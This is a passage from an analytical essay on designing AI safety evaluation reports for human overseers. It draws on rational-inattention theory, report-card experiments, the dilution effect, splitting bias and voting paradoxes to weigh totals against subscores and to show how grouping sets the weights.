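If *c* is between ½ and 2, an overseer with a full report learns roughly which way the model moved but never identifies the unchanged cases. She always assigns probability 2/3 to one extreme and 1/3 to "unchanged", so she chooses 2/3 or −2/3. Her average squared error is 0.222.

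The writer can improve on this by downplaying, which means reporting some extreme results as unchanged, or by exaggerating, which means reporting unchanged results as extreme. The overseer knows the rule but not which results the writer has altered. Applying the solution to equally likely states gives these errors.

| Cost *c* | Error with a full report | Best report | Error with the best report |
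|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Full | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.222 | Call 7% of "worse" and "better" results "unchanged" | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.222 | Combine "unchanged" with "better" | 0.167 |
| 1.75 | 0.222 | Call 83% of "unchanged" results "better" and 17% "worse" | 0.200 |
| 2.5 | 0.667 | Nothing helps | 0.667 |

Partial disclosure is best only when reading is moderately difficult. When reading is easy, the overseer reads everything anyway, and when it is very hard, no report is worth reading. At a difficulty of 0.6, downplaying works because it makes the message "unchanged" slightly less certain, which brings it closer to the other two messages and makes it just easy enough to learn. The overseer makes better decisions but works harder. The sum of her error and her reading effort rises from 0.356 to 0.396, so she would have preferred the full report.

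A safety report could not deliberately call a worse model unchanged, even 7% of the time. It could combine two categories, because the report would still be true. At a cost of 1, the best report tells the overseer only whether the model got worse, much like a gate. A report that told the overseer only whether the model got better would have the same expected loss, because the loss function treats both mistakes alike, but an overseer worried about harm would prefer the first report.

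The example also shows that withholding information is risky when the writer doesn't know the overseer's costs. If the writer prepares the downplayed report for a cost of 0.6 but the true cost is 0.8, the overseer stops reading it carefully and her error rises to 0.280, which is worse than with a full report. Combining "unchanged" with "better" lowers the error from 0.222 to 0.167 at any cost between ½ and 1.5. Below ½, it raises the error from zero to 0.167. Between 1.5 and 2, the overseer ignores the combined report, and the error rises from 0.222 to 0.667. A writer who knows the overseer's costs only roughly therefore has more to lose than to gain from withholding, and it is hard to see how the writer could measure those costs precisely.

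### What the models leave out

For a report designer, the biggest omission in the three-state example is how hard the report is to read. The overseer's effort in the example depends only on how much she learns about the AI model, so a clear sentence and a table of 100 figures take the same effort if they teach her the same thing. Lipnowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of effort suits processing available data, and that a rival model by Bloedel and Segal better captures the effort of deciphering a message. An overseer reading an evaluation report has to do both.

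The theory also assumes that readers know what is worth reading. Maćkowiak and colleagues think it best describes repeated decisions, where people can learn a good strategy from experience, and is less suited to new, quick, one-off decisions. A regulator who reads similar reports every month may therefore come close to the ideal, but a board member facing her first release decision probably won't. The theory also may not account for simple limits of perception. In one experiment that Maćkowiak and colleagues cite, people made more mistakes when a signal appeared in an unusual place on a screen, although the standard version of the theory implies that the place shouldn't matter.

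Other assumptions about attention can reverse the advice to withhold detail. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) assumes that the reader can't pick out parts of a report. She chooses only how likely she is to take it in at all, and a more informative report makes the effort more worthwhile. Cutting detail could then make readers less likely to take in the report instead of focusing their attention. Dall'Ara's sender wants a particular decision, as does the sender in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013), who may overload readers on purpose, but the effect on the reader's effort doesn't depend on the sender's motives. Whether a shorter report focuses overseers or discourages them from reading depends on how they read, which can't be determined from any of these models.

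## What experiments with readers have found

Researchers have tested whether shorter reports help readers make better choices. Most of these experiments concern health care, where governments and insurers publish report cards on hospitals, doctors and insurance plans. Typically, members of the public see one version of a report card and choose a provider, and the researchers count how many choose well. Overseers of AI usually have more training than these readers, and they often have to decide whether one system has a serious failure rather than pick the best of several options.

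### Fewer figures about hospitals and health plans

*Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) argues for short report cards, based on three studies of hospital choice in a convenience sample of 303 working-age adults. In the study that varied length, some participants saw five facts about each of three hospitals, all on cost or quality, while others saw nine, including some unrelated to either. People with the shorter list understood the important figures better and more often chose a higher-quality hospital.

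The other two studies changed the presentation instead of the length. People chose better hospitals when Peters and colleagues made only the more important measure easier to evaluate, and when a higher number meant better performance. The benefits were greatest for people who were less able to understand and use numbers, so a technically trained overseer would probably gain less. The extra facts in the longer list weren't about quality, so the result on length supports cutting irrelevant material more than it supports cutting subscores.

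A Dutch experiment found that the number of facts people saw about hospitals had no effect on their choices. In *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* (Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues, 2012), 414 people saw 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about three hospitals that perform hip and knee replacements. In each group, 97% to 99% chose the best hospital. People who saw seven facts understood them slightly less well than people who saw three, but comprehension did not clearly fall with 11 or 15. Age, education and literacy affected comprehension more than the number of facts.

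Zwijnenberg and colleagues suggest that their task was easier than the one Peters and colleagues used. In the study by Peters and colleagues, the best hospital was also the most expensive, so people had to weigh quality against price. In their Dutch study, one hospital matched or beat the others on every measure, and people could identify it from the line on doctors' conduct alone. A dangerous AI system may instead have good scores on every line except one. The Dutch result doesn't show how many overseers would miss that line in a list of 15.

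Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer* describes two experiments by Jessica Greene and colleagues in which 1,025 adults chose a health insurance plan. They were about 14 points more likely to choose a good, affordable plan when they saw a summary of its costs instead of five separate figures. Moving the quality stars from above the costs to beside them made a difference of about 15 points. Numerate people chose better, but the simpler displays helped them as much as they helped everyone else, which makes it more plausible that trained readers would benefit too.

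Greene thinks length was only part of the problem. In her view, people who see five cost figures infer that cost matters more than quality, an example of splitting bias. A designer who removed figures evenly from cost and quality might therefore see a smaller improvement.

### Summaries with and without the detail

*Improving Patients’ Choice of Clinician by Including Roll-up Measures* (Cerully, Parker and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the choice between a total and its subscores. The researchers asked 550 US adults to choose one of 12 fictional doctors on a realistic website. One group saw 12 star ratings for each doctor, four each for patient experience, clinical quality and safety. Another group saw only one combined rating per category, and a third saw all 15 ratings. A choice counted as poor if another doctor was at least as good in all three categories and better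 in at least one.

| Ratings shown for each doctor | Poor choices | Average number of actions on the website |
|---|---|---|
| 12 detailed ratings | 36.3% | 14.9 |
| Three category ratings | 23.4% | 10.5 |
| All 15 | 25.6% | 19.2 |

People who saw only the detailed ratings did more work and made worse choices than people who saw only the summaries. Adding the detailed ratings to the summaries also increased the work but hardly changed the rate of poor choices. This is the best available evidence for printing both, but it is imprecise. With about 183 people in each group, the results are compatible with the added detail lowering the rate of poor choices by as much as 7 percentage points or raising it by as much as 11.

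The scoring also favoured the summaries, because Cerully and colleagues judged each choice by the three category ratings, which two of the groups could read directly and the third had to work out. Someone who rejected a doctor because of one terrible safety rating could have been marked wrong if the doctor's average for safety was good, yet an overseer might be right to reject an AI system for that reason. The experiment therefore shows that summaries help people find the option with the best averages, but it didn't test whether summaries hide a critical failure.

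### Stars against numbers

Making each score coarser, for example by printing three stars instead of 87%, also simplifies a report. Emmert and Schlesinger (2017) tested this in an online survey of 1,350 people in February 2015. Respondents chose a hospital from a report card that gave clinical results as numbers, words or stars. With numbers, 56.0% chose the hospital with the best clinical results. With words, 48.1% did, and with stars, 47.3%.

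This is consistent with the experiment on doctors. Combining four ratings into one gives readers fewer things to compare, but replacing percentages with stars leaves them with just as many and makes some different scores look the same. Some of the remaining choices may not have been mistakes, since people may have had good reasons to choose a hospital with slightly worse clinical results.

How well people find the worst option is more relevant to safety reports. In *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients’ decision making* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2017), 515 people in the Chinese province of Yunnan had to pick out the best and worst doctors from posters showing how often doctors prescribed antibiotics and injections, which doctors in the region overuse. The format didn't significantly affect whether people found the best doctor. But the odds of finding the worst one were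 2.6 times as high with numbers as with stars, and about half as high when the doctors were listed in no particular order. The researchers suspect that people see any star as praise, so one star is a confusing way to mark a bad result.

These findings are suggestive at most. The team compared five formats with the standard one on seven outcomes, which makes 35 tests. After adjusting for age, gender and literacy, the smallest *p*-value they mention is 0.016, so none of the differences would pass a Bonferroni correction. The poster with 18 doctors instead of nine also seemed to reduce the share of people who answered everything correctly, but that difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the same three factors.

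Real report cards vary far more than these experimental versions. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* describes a test in which 2,027 people each used three of ten online report cards to look for the hospital with the lowest death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. On average, about 61% found it. The share was 77% on one site but only 27% on another, where 36% said they couldn't answer. The sites differed in many ways, so the test can't show which feature caused the gap. But the 50-point gap is much larger than any effect of length in these experiments, so a badly designed table of five subscores could easily be harder to use than a good table of 15.

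Developers often put sample conversations next to their scores, much as health-care websites add patients' comments. In *Choosing Doctors Wisely*, a simulated-choice experiment with 688 participants, comments made people engage more with the information on quality but make worse decisions. Emmert and Schlesinger found no significant effect, with 51.4% choosing the best hospital with comments and 49.7% without. So an overseer who spends longer on a report with vivid examples isn't necessarily judging the system better.

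### Does irrelevant information weaken relevant information?

A report that contains one dangerous result usually contains many unrelated ones. A score of 99% on election questions, for example, shouldn't make a score of 80% on self-harm less worrying. Psychologists have claimed that people do make this kind of mistake, which they call the dilution effect.

Suppose one test result is eight times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, and another is equally likely from both. If the results are independent, the pair is still 8 × 1 = 8 times as likely from a dangerous system. A reader who averages the two numbers instead of multiplying them gets (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, so adding the uninformative result makes the evidence of danger seem weaker. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes this sort of averaging as a possible explanation of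 the dilution effect.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley made the effect well known in 1981. They asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. People predicted grades far from the average when they knew only the hours, but closer to it, sometimes much closer, when they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept.

In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked whether people avoid this mistake when they have to justify their judgement. They gave 160 students a similar task, telling half to expect a recorded interview about how they had used the information and the other half that their answers were confidential. The table shows how far the predicted grades were from the average of 3.0.

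| Information about the student | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance by 45% for students who didn't expect an interview and by 82% for those who did. The result was similar when the same students judged whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability makes people use more of the information they are given but doesn't help them tell which of it is useful. Students who expected to explain themselves worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One took cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and therefore of bad grades.

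This would be worrying for AI reports, since overseers usually have to defend their decisions. But accountability also had a benefit, because students who expected an interview made more use of the relevant extra facts. An accountable overseer might therefore make better use of an informative subscore and also be more easily distracted by an uninformative one.

*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence of dilution when 796 people predicted a student's grades with or without irrelevant facts, in a study whose plan was registered in advance. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result, because an even split of 796 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The 1989 results for students who didn't expect an interview imply an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations,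 but they came from groups of only 20 people. Highhouse and colleagues tested only the basic effect, so accountability could still produce dilution that doesn't occur without it.

*The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports dilution in moral judgements too. In its four studies, 2,535 participants judged the character of people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant details made the judgements less extreme in both cases, and the effect was more robust for bad behaviour. Judging a model that has helped someone do harm may be more like this task than like predicting grades. But an overseer reads failure rates rather than a story about a person, and doesn't have to judge the model's character.

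*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether the irrelevant information causes the error. Participants looked at simple images and estimated how strongly the evidence favoured one answer over another, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the correct value. People judged the evidence accurately when it contained both relevant and irrelevant parts, but overestimated the relevant part when they saw it alone. In the example above, they would correctly answer 8 for the pair but might answer 12 for the informative result by itself. The researchers suggest this happens because people make guesses about features they can't see.

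If overseers do the same, removing subscores could make their judgement worse. Someone who sees only the bad score on self-harm might assume that the model does badly on everything, and the good scores on other hazards would correct that. Simple images are very different from safety reports, so this is only a possibility. But it means that a weaker reaction to a longer report doesn't prove the report misled anyone.

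Irrelevant information can still weaken a judgement in some tasks (the dilution effect), but the evidence doesn't support a general law, and nobody has shown that extra subscores affect overseers this way. The possible effect is a reason to put a critical failure where the overseer will see it first. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* takes a similar approach in tests of students on diamond prices and cars' fuel economy, presenting clues one at a time instead of all together. The dilution effect is a weak reason to leave other subscores out of the report, and the time they take to read is a better one.

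### A one-page card about an AI system

One experiment, reported in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), did use documents about AI. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues condensed a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits into a single card. They recruited 235 people in the US: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Each participant worked with the card for one hypothetical supermarket system and the report for another. One system recognizes customers' faces at the checkout, and the other reads number plates in the car park.

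After reading each document, participants wrote an email recommending or opposing the system. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Participants also filled in a standard usability questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100.

| Readers | Email quality (report, card) | Usability (report, card) | Average time (report, card) |
|---|---|---|---|
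| Developers | 2.17, 3.53 | 59, 67 | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31, 3.59 | 58, 69 | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91, 2.92 | 49, 63 | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s |

The card did better than the report on every measure in every group. The emails improved at least as much for developers and compliance experts as for the public, which makes this the strongest evidence that trained readers also benefit from a shorter document. It is only indirect evidence about subscores, because the card differed from the report in wording and layout as well as length.

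The marking scheme probably also favoured participants who used the card. An email got full marks if it was specific, made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and ways of reducing the risks. The card had a labelled place for each of these topics, so a participant could score well by taking a point from each. Bogucka and colleagues also left the decision to the participants and treated no answer as wrong, so the experiment shows that the card helped people argue for a decision but not that it helped them reach the right one.

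Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision. One developer wrote that there might be "something missing in the big picture", and some compliance experts wanted fuller explanations. Although the card did better than the report on every measure, 42% of developers and 42% of compliance experts preferred the report, compared with 30% of the public. In earlier work by Bracamonte and colleagues, which Bogucka and colleagues cite, non-experts similarly found short descriptions of an AI model easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short version.

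It is hard to know how seriously to take such complaints. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett point out in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* that people often ask for more information even though they can use only a limited number of variables in a decision. But a compliance expert who wants more detail may be right. If the card had left out a serious problem described in the report, its readers could have recommended a dangerous system in emails that were otherwise excellent.

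### The experiment that is missing

Experiments with trained readers are rare, and the few that exist often vary something other than the number of scores. Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial in which 402 US primary care doctors responded to common clinical situations. When software suggested at least two suitable alternatives to a treatment, 62% of the doctors chose one, compared with 44% when it suggested only one. Suggesting more than two brought no further improvement. The trial shows that trained people can handle more than one option, though choosing among good treatments is a very different task from looking for a bad score.

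There seems to be no published experiment in which overseers read the same AI evaluation with different numbers of subscores and had to find a planted failure. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could use a test of ten hazards in ten languages, like the earlier examples, but with 100 prompts for each combination so that few combinations look bad by chance. A sound model would pass about 98% of the prompts in every combination. The researchers would create two faulty models, one that fails 40% of the prompts in a single combination and one that fails 20% of the prompts for one hazard across all ten languages.

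| Version of the report | Failure in one cell | Failure across one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten hazard subscores | 94.2% in one, 98% in nine | 80% in one, 98% in nine |
| 100 cells | 60% in one, 98% in 99 | 80% in ten, 98% in 90 |

The researchers would randomly assign each safety staff member, regulator and board member to one version, and everyone would have the same layout and time limit. Each reader would decide whether to release the model, restrict it or order more tests, and would say where any problem was. Some readers would need to expect an interview about their decision, because the question Tetlock and Boettger raised about accountability is still open.

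Readers should also see reports on sound models. Otherwise, a person who rejected every model would appear to have found every failure. The proportion of reports that show a failure matters too, because people who know it is half will probably search harder than a safety officer who has read 20 clean reports in a row. A realistic test would make failures uncommon and wouldn't tell readers how many to expect.

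The results would show how much of a report people read. Overseers who open only a few scores at random will usually miss the single bad cell in the grid. Almost all of those who scan the whole table will find it, because a score of 60% stands out among scores near 98%. If overseers do scan the whole table, the longer report would be better for detecting a failure in one cell, since the hazard subscore of 94.2% is much less striking. The ten hazard subscores might still be better for recognizing a failure that affects a whole hazard, because the reader wouldn't have to connect ten separate cells.

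The experiment wouldn't need to be much larger than the one on the card. Suppose each reader sees one faulty report, and 70% find the failure with one version and 50% with another. About 90 readers per version would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 120 after correcting for comparisons among all three versions. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would take about 385 per version even without the correction. That many regulators would be hard to recruit, so researchers would probably have to settle for detecting large differences or ask each reader to judge several faulty reports.

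## Grouping and weighting the subscores

Even when the number of subscores is fixed, a designer has to decide which items go into each group. The grouping determines which failures readers can see and, if the report has a total, often how much each failure counts toward it.

### What each breakdown can show

The three hypothetical models had the same total, but A's failures were spread evenly, B's were all on one hazard, and C's were all in one language. In a report by hazard, C looks just like A, so readers wouldn't learn about its weak language. They wouldn't learn about the hazard B fails on from a report by language, where B looks just like A.

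A fault lowers a subscore by the extra failure rate it causes, multiplied by the share of the subscore's prompts that it affects. B's fault causes a failure rate of 20% on one hazard. It affects all 100 prompts in that hazard's subscore, so that subscore falls by 20 points. It affects only 10 of the 100 prompts in each language, so each language subscore falls by two points. A good breakdown therefore puts the prompts that a single fault would affect into the same group.

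The designer should start from the suspected causes of failure and prioritize those that would lead the overseer to do different things.

| Suspected cause | Breakdown that would reveal it | What the overseer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Little safety training in some languages | Language | Restrict the languages |
| Little safety training on some dangers | Hazard | Block those topics |
| Safety instructions lose their effect over time | Length of conversation | Limit the length |
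| Only the developer's own app has safety instructions | App or direct access | Set conditions for direct access |

The labels that come with a set of prompts may not match any of these causes. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested 12 models on five categories of harm, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some of the requests came from HarmBench, a public collection that files fraud under "illegal". Pal made fraud its own category, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 76% of the fraud requests, compared with 53% for cybercrime. With about 80 prompts per category, each figure could be off by up to 11 points, but the gap is still large. Ten of the 12 models complied more often with both fraud and cybercrime requests than with requests involving misinformation or chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so a test of weapons alone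 would have missed these weaker areas.

Pal also broke the results down by location, sending the same prompts through five cities. For the three models with complete data, the differences between cities were no larger than chance would produce. This is only a weak reason to leave location out of a report, because those models received the prompts through an intermediary that may have hidden the city.

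A designer with results from earlier models can run a similar check on any breakdown. If a model's 20 failures fell at random into ten equal groups, the counts would have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Model B's counts have a standard deviation of 6 by hazard and 0 by language. If a breakdown's counts never vary more than they would by chance, the breakdown probably doesn't match any cause of failure so far, although it might match a future one.

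### When to print two breakdowns

If two causes are plausible and would lead to different actions, the report can give both breakdowns. With ten hazards and ten languages, that takes 20 lines instead of the 100 in the full grid, which is enough to tell A, B and C apart.

Subscores by topic and by language can also locate a single bad combination. If a model fails all ten prompts about self-harm in Thai and no others, the self-harm and Thai subscores are both 90% and the rest are 100%. Two bad combinations are harder to locate, because a model that fails on self-harm in Thai and fraud in Hindi has the same 20 subscores as one that fails on self-harm in Hindi and fraud in Thai.

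Some faults don't show in either breakdown. Suppose a larger test has 100 prompts for each combination, and a model fails 20 of the 100 in each of ten combinations, no two of which share a hazard or a language. Every hazard and every language then has 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, so all 20 subscores are 98%. Testers should therefore check every combination, even if they publish only the two lists, and name any that is clearly worse than the rest.

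Groups can also overlap. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AutomationBench-AA, a test of 657 office tasks with results broken down by business domain and by app. Each task belongs to one of six domains, such as finance or sales, but may involve several apps, such as Gmail and Slack, so one failed task can lower several app subscores. Three low app subscores may therefore reflect one problem, and averaging the app subscores doesn't give the total.

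### How grouping sets the weights

Suppose two systems, X and Y, take a test with three kinds of harmful content and one weapons hazard.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three content harms | 92 | 84 |
| Weapons | 70 | 90 |
| Average of the four subscores | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| Average of two groups, content and weapons | 81 | 87 |

X leads if every subscore counts equally, but Y leads by six points if every group counts equally. The two averages differ only in the weight on weapons, which is a quarter in the first and a half in the second. If *w* is that weight, X's total is 92 − 22*w* and Y's is 84 + 6*w*, so Y leads whenever *w* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

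Small changes to the list of subscores are enough to reverse the ranking. If the designer merges two of the content harms and averages the three remaining subscores, weapons get a third of the weight and Y leads. Y also leads if the designer keeps the content harms separate but splits weapons into chemical and biological, because the two weapons subscores then have two-fifths of the weight. A designer could easily make either change for clarity without noticing its effect on the ranking.

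*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers a simple way to give groups equal influence. Each task gets a weight of one divided by the number of tasks in its group, so a group with three tasks counts as much as a group with two. But weighting groups equally is still a choice, and someone has to decide how to group the tasks.

The weights also determine how much a single item counts. In version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of language models, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the total each to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, and HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. One Terminal-Bench task therefore counts about 15 times as much as one HLE-Diamond question. That may be reasonable, since the tasks are much longer, but a reader who saw only the category weights wouldn't know about the difference.

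Overseers may find it easier to compare consequences than to choose percentages. To decide between X and Y, an overseer only has to judge whether a fall of 20 points on weapons is worse than a fall of eight points on all three content harms. If it is, she should prefer Y. If 70 on weapons is unacceptable whatever the other scores are, a gate rules out X without any weights. When the ranking does depend on the weights, the report can print the weight at which it changes ("Y leads if weapons count for more than 29%"), so readers with different priorities can draw their own conclusions.

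### Counting one result twice

Weights can be misleading even when the designer sets them explicitly, because two subscores may contain the same result. Pal's study has a clear example in an appendix, a composite safety score that combines four measures:

1. how often jailbreaks succeed;
2. how often replies are neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer;
3. how much more often jailbreaks succeed than plain harmful requests;
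4. the gap between the model's results on cybercrime and on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

The first and third measures have a correlation of 0.996 across the 12 models. Plain requests rarely succeed (2% to 17% of the time), so subtracting their success rate from the jailbreak rate leaves nearly the same information. The composite is a geometric mean of four equally weighted parts, so the jailbreak rate has about half the influence on it instead of a quarter.

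Pal acknowledges the double counting and uses the composite only to describe the models. Recalculating the composite from Pal's figures without the third measure cuts Llama-3.1-70B's lead over Phi-3.5-mini from about six points to about four, but Llama stays ahead. The double counting could change the order of two models with closer scores.

A designer can check for double counting by asking whether one wrong answer would lower two subscores. If it would, the designer can drop one from the total, or split a single weight between them, and still report both. A high correlation alone is weaker evidence of double counting, because two correlated benchmarks may each measure something the other misses.

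### Splitting bias

If a report has no total, readers weigh the subscores themselves. They may give a topic more weight because it has more subscores, a tendency called splitting bias.

*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) describes a study in which people weighted the attributes of three objectives. The researchers varied the level of detail, using three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, but it was somewhat smaller when people judged whole options and the researchers calculated the weights from those judgements. Weber and colleagues thought that extra detail makes a topic more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

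*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) proposes a different explanation, anchoring, in which people start by giving every entry the same weight and then adjust too little towards their real preferences. In the study, employees of an electric utility weighted economic and environmental effects twice, once in a flat list and once in a hierarchy, and the results were consistent with anchoring.

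For example, suppose an overseer believes weapons deserve 30% of the weight, but she starts from equal weights and adjusts only halfway toward that figure. If the report has one line on content and one on weapons, she moves the weight on weapons from 50% to 40%. If it has three lines on content and one on weapons, she moves it from 25% to 27.5%. At the 30% she believes is right, Y is slightly better than X, but with the longer list she would choose X.

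Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected to drawing conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. Averages tend towards even weights, so a group can appear biased when few of its members are. Suppose everyone believes content and weapons deserve 50% each, but a fifth of people fill in the form at random. If the form has one line for each, the average weight on content is 50%. If it has three lines for content and one for weapons, the random answers give content 75% on average, which raises the group average to 55%, even though the split affected nobody who answered seriously.

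Splitting can also lower a topic's weight. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment that found changes in both directions. Its explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect the order of their preferences and only partly their strength, so converting the answers into percentages distorts the weights. Suppose an overseer gives each line half as many points as the one she ranks above it. If she ranks content above weapons, content gets 67% of the weight. If the report splits content into three lines and she ranks each of them below weapons, content gets only 47% in total. For another overseer, who ranked weapons first from the start, the same split would raise content's weight from 33% to 47%.

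In the most recent study, *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026), 400 people chose between pairs of gambles for real money. Participants saw each pair in a table with a column for each possible outcome, showing its probability and the payoff from each gamble. The researchers then split the outcome that favoured the safer gamble into several columns with the same payoffs and the same total probability. The table below gives the share of people who chose the safer gamble.

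| Columns added by splitting | First outcome split | Last outcome split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 50.8% |
| One | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Two | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Three | 79.8% | 82.3% |

Across the whole experiment, the first split raised the share by about 19.5 percentage points, a second added six or seven, and a third had little further effect. When Guhling and Römeis moved one of the new columns to the far right, the share was one to eight points lower than when they left the columns in place, though only the largest of the three differences was clearly significant.

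Their model resembles the anchoring explanation. Leaving position aside, it gives an outcome with probability *p* that fills *m* of *n* columns the weight

γ*p* + (1 − γ)*m*/*n*,

where γ is between 0 and 1. In a table with two columns, splitting one of them raises its share of the columns from a half to two-thirds, then three-quarters, then four-fifths. Each step is smaller than the last, which matches the pattern in the results.

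This experiment partly answers the objection about averages, because each person saw both versions of a choice and the researchers could count how many switched towards the safer gamble and how many switched away. After one split, about 77% of those who switched moved towards the safer gamble, so the effect is common but not universal. Lack of information doesn't explain the switches, because people could see every probability.

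Choosing a gamble is very different from judging a safety report, and overseers who agree on weights in advance may resist the effect. If the result carries over, splitting one line on weapons into two would produce most of the effect, and adding more lines would change little. A designer can check for the bias by asking overseers for weights twice, with the topics divided differently each time. If the two sets of weights differ, asking about specific trade-offs is safer than averaging them.

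### Ranking by votes instead of averages

A designer might try to avoid weights by treating each subscore as a vote, so that one model ranks above another if it does better on more subscores. Voting is also convenient when subscores have different units, such as percent correct and seconds.

Grouping still matters because each line gets one vote. X beats Y three to one on the four subscores, but they tie if the subscores are grouped into content and weapons. The 20-point gap on weapons also counts only as much as an eight-point gap on one of the content harms.

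Voting can also fail to produce a ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They ranked three older models by accuracy, speed and answer length, with shorter answers ranked higher.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
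| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Ranking models by majority vote, with each measure counting as one vote, can leave no winner. In one example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues used three measures of accuracy and efficiency and found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. Because they were searching for cycles, this shows that most subjects contain at least one, but not that most comparisons produce one.

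The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Applied to subscores, his theorem concerns five conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a single consistent ranking of the models.
3. If every subscore puts one model above another, the final ranking does too.
4. The order of two models depends only on how the subscores order those two.
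5. No single subscore always decides the result.

With at least three models and two subscores, no rule based only on rankings can meet all five conditions. Majority voting breaks the second when it produces a cycle. Ranking models by their average position avoids cycles but breaks the fourth. In one MMLU subject, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average position and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. This moved Claude down one place on speed without changing GPT-3.5's place, so Claude fell below GPT-3.5 overall.

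Arrow's theorem does not apply to an ordinary average of scores, because an average uses the size of the differences between models as well as their order. Rofin and colleagues compared aggregation rules on GLUE, a language benchmark with 30 systems. They started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. With the Borda rule, which ranks systems by average position, a new system changed the existing order about eight times per run. With a plain average, this never happened. But an average needs comparable units and explicit weights, and it is no longer stable if testers rescale the scores to fit the models in the table. Pal's composite rescales this way, giving the best model on each measure 100 and the worst 0, so a new best or worst model on a measure can change the other models' scores.

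### When subscores can agree on a ranking

Arrow's first condition is stricter than a designer needs, because real subscores don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions. The first two patterns require an odd number of subscores.

- The rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can stand in a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each subscore has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. With three models, this means that one of them never comes last. In the formal logic example, each model comes last once.
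- They are *group-separable* if any set of three or more models contains a group that each subscore puts either entirely above or entirely below the others.
- They are close to unanimous if any two subscores disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often these patterns occur by combining 83 sets of models with different sets of measures. When they used three measures at a time, the results depended heavily on which three they chose.

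| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The accuracy measures are nearly duplicates, since they all check whether the answer is right and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they accept. In the second row, two of the three votes come from these measures and usually outvote the third, so the ranking is consistent largely because it counts accuracy twice. A consistent ranking is therefore not evidence that the set of subscores is well designed.

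Gordienko and colleagues also cite Zhang and Hardt (2024), who used Arrow's theorem to describe a trade-off between a benchmark's diversity and the stability of its ranking. If every task ranks the models in the same order, adding another model can't change that order, but the extra tasks add no information about the ranking. Tasks that order the models differently add information but make the overall ranking less stable. A designer who chose subscores for their added value should therefore expect some instability.

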